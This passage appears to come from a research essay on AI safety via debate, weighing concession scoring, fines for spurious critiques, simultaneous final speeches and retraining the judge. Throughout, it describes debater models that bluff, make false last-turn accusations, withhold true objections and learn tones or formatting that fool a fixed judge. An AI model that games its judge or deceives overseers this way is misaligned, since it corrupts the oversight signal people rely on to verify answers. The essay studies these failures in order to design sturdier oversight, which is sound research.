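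Shah argued that if every statement has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule that depends on the judge can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes true statements from false ones. The author agreed and conceded in an added note that the essay gave little reason to prefer its scoring to a zero-sum game. The author still hoped that, even if false rebuttals always exist, they would be harder to find during training than true ones.

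Vojtěch Kovařík warned in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020) that changes to the payoffs that look helpful could break debate. He imagines being a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise his chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. He would speak up if a confused judge declares a draw, but he would do better to say nothing if confusion makes both sides lose. Any payoff that lets the debaters raise their combined reward gives them a similar reason to criticize each other less.

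Nobody seems to have trained debaters with the +1 and −2 scoring. The DeepMind team allowed draws in some preliminary runs, which did no better than runs without a critic, but a draw is not the same as a reward for conceding. Prover-estimator debate avoids part of the problem by letting the opponent state a probability instead of claiming a flaw, though the debaters hardly learned when Guan and Hou tried a version of it.

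### Fining the critic for spurious objections

The researchers who trained the Qwen critic have suggested penalizing it heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This makes sense only if the critic has an honest alternative. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* notes that one side always has to lie in an ordinary zero-sum debate, so a penalty for lying would punish that side for doing what its role requires. If the critic may concede, the penalty gives it a reason to concede rather than lie.

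Suppose conceding earns 0, winning earns 1, and the critic pays a fine of *F* when its objection is ruled spurious. A bluff convinces the judge 30% of the time and is exposed by the proposer 50% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 − 0.5*F*. A true objection convinces the judge 50% of the time and is wrongly ruled spurious 20% of the time, so it is worth 0.5 − 0.2*F*. Any fine above 0.6 deters the bluff, and the critic will still make the true objection as long as the fine is below 2.5.

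But the proposer can now also win by getting true objections ruled spurious. If it learned to do this 60% of the time, and true objections convinced the judge only 30% of the time, the critic would withhold them at any fine above 0.5. Any fine large enough to deter bluffing would then also deter true objections.

If the judge of the debate also decides which objections are spurious, it can make the same mistakes twice. Software is more reliable for the few things it can check, such as quotations, but a critic penalized only for false quotations might turn to complaints too vague to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends rewarding checks that someone could show to be false, which would give the critic less reason to be vague.

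The DeepMind judge decides only whether the final answer is correct. If the critic finds a real gap in the reasoning, the judge can no longer rely on the proposer's derivation and may have to solve the problem itself. The objection is true even if the answer is right, so penalizing it would discourage useful criticism. Without a penalty, though, the critic can win by pointing out gaps that don't affect the answer. Scoring the reasoning separately might help, but no published work has tested either this or the proposed penalty.

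### Speaking at the same time

To address the Qwen critic's last-turn attacks, the same researchers suggest having both debaters make their final statements simultaneously, so that the critic can't tailor its last speech to the proposer's. Debaters can train this way. Arnesen and colleagues trained theirs in debates with two simultaneous turns, and the OpenAI team also had both sides move together. But those debaters defended rival positions, so their results don't show whether the rule would stop a critic from attacking late.

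Elasky thinks it would only partly work, because a critic could still save a new false charge for its last statement, and a proposer speaking at the same time couldn't answer the charge. American policy debate, a competitive format for schools and colleges, forbids new arguments in the closing speeches. Elasky suggests a similar rule for AI debaters, allowing an argument only in the first speech or in direct response to something new. The judge would have to enforce this rule. A critic could get around it by mentioning every possible objection in its first speech and developing one later. Human debaters already speak at about 300 words a minute to fit more arguments into their limited time.

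Elasky also mentions an earlier idea of letting a debater give up some reward in exchange for another round. Suppose a last-minute accusation cuts the proposer's chance of winning from 80% to 40%, and a reply would raise it to 70%. The proposer gains if it gives up less than 0.3 in reward for the reply. The critic might then make false accusations just to make the proposer give up reward.

Africa and Elasky both doubt that copying more rules from human competitions will help much. They think these competitions are more useful as evidence of how debate can go wrong. Elasky says that debaters often don't argue about the announced topic at all in the formats that competitors have worked hardest to exploit.

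### Retraining the judge

The DeepMind judge never changed, so a tone that fooled it early in training could keep fooling it. The team suspects that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents this, and they rely on the opposing debater to do so. Another option is to keep retraining the judge on recent debates about questions with known answers. After training on enough debates in which a bluff failed, the judge would stop rewarding it.

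Anthropic trained judges, as did Arnesen and colleagues, but neither group retrained them repeatedly while a critic learned new ways to bluff. Their experiments therefore show only that judges can improve.

If most of the answers in the retraining data are right, the judge can score well by ignoring the critic and accepting every answer, and the proposer could then get any answer accepted. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers would remove this shortcut, because the judge could do better than chance only by examining the solution and the objection. That would encourage the judge to check criticism, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found to matter. A developer could also try asking for such checks in the judge's prompt, which costs much less than retraining.

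The critic would presumably look for the judge's next weakness, and the two could keep adapting to each other indefinitely. A judge that had seen many emphatic bluffs might also reject a sound objection because it was in bold type. On questions without an answer key, people or a stronger model would have to supply the correct verdicts, and the debaters could learn to exploit the mistakes in those verdicts too.

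Judge-hacking tricks spread easily between questions, which might be an advantage here. If the same bluffs fool a judge in mathematics and elsewhere, training it to resist them on problems with answer keys could also protect it on problems without them. Researchers could test this by retraining a judge on mathematics debates and checking whether the same bluffs still fool it in debates about computer programs.
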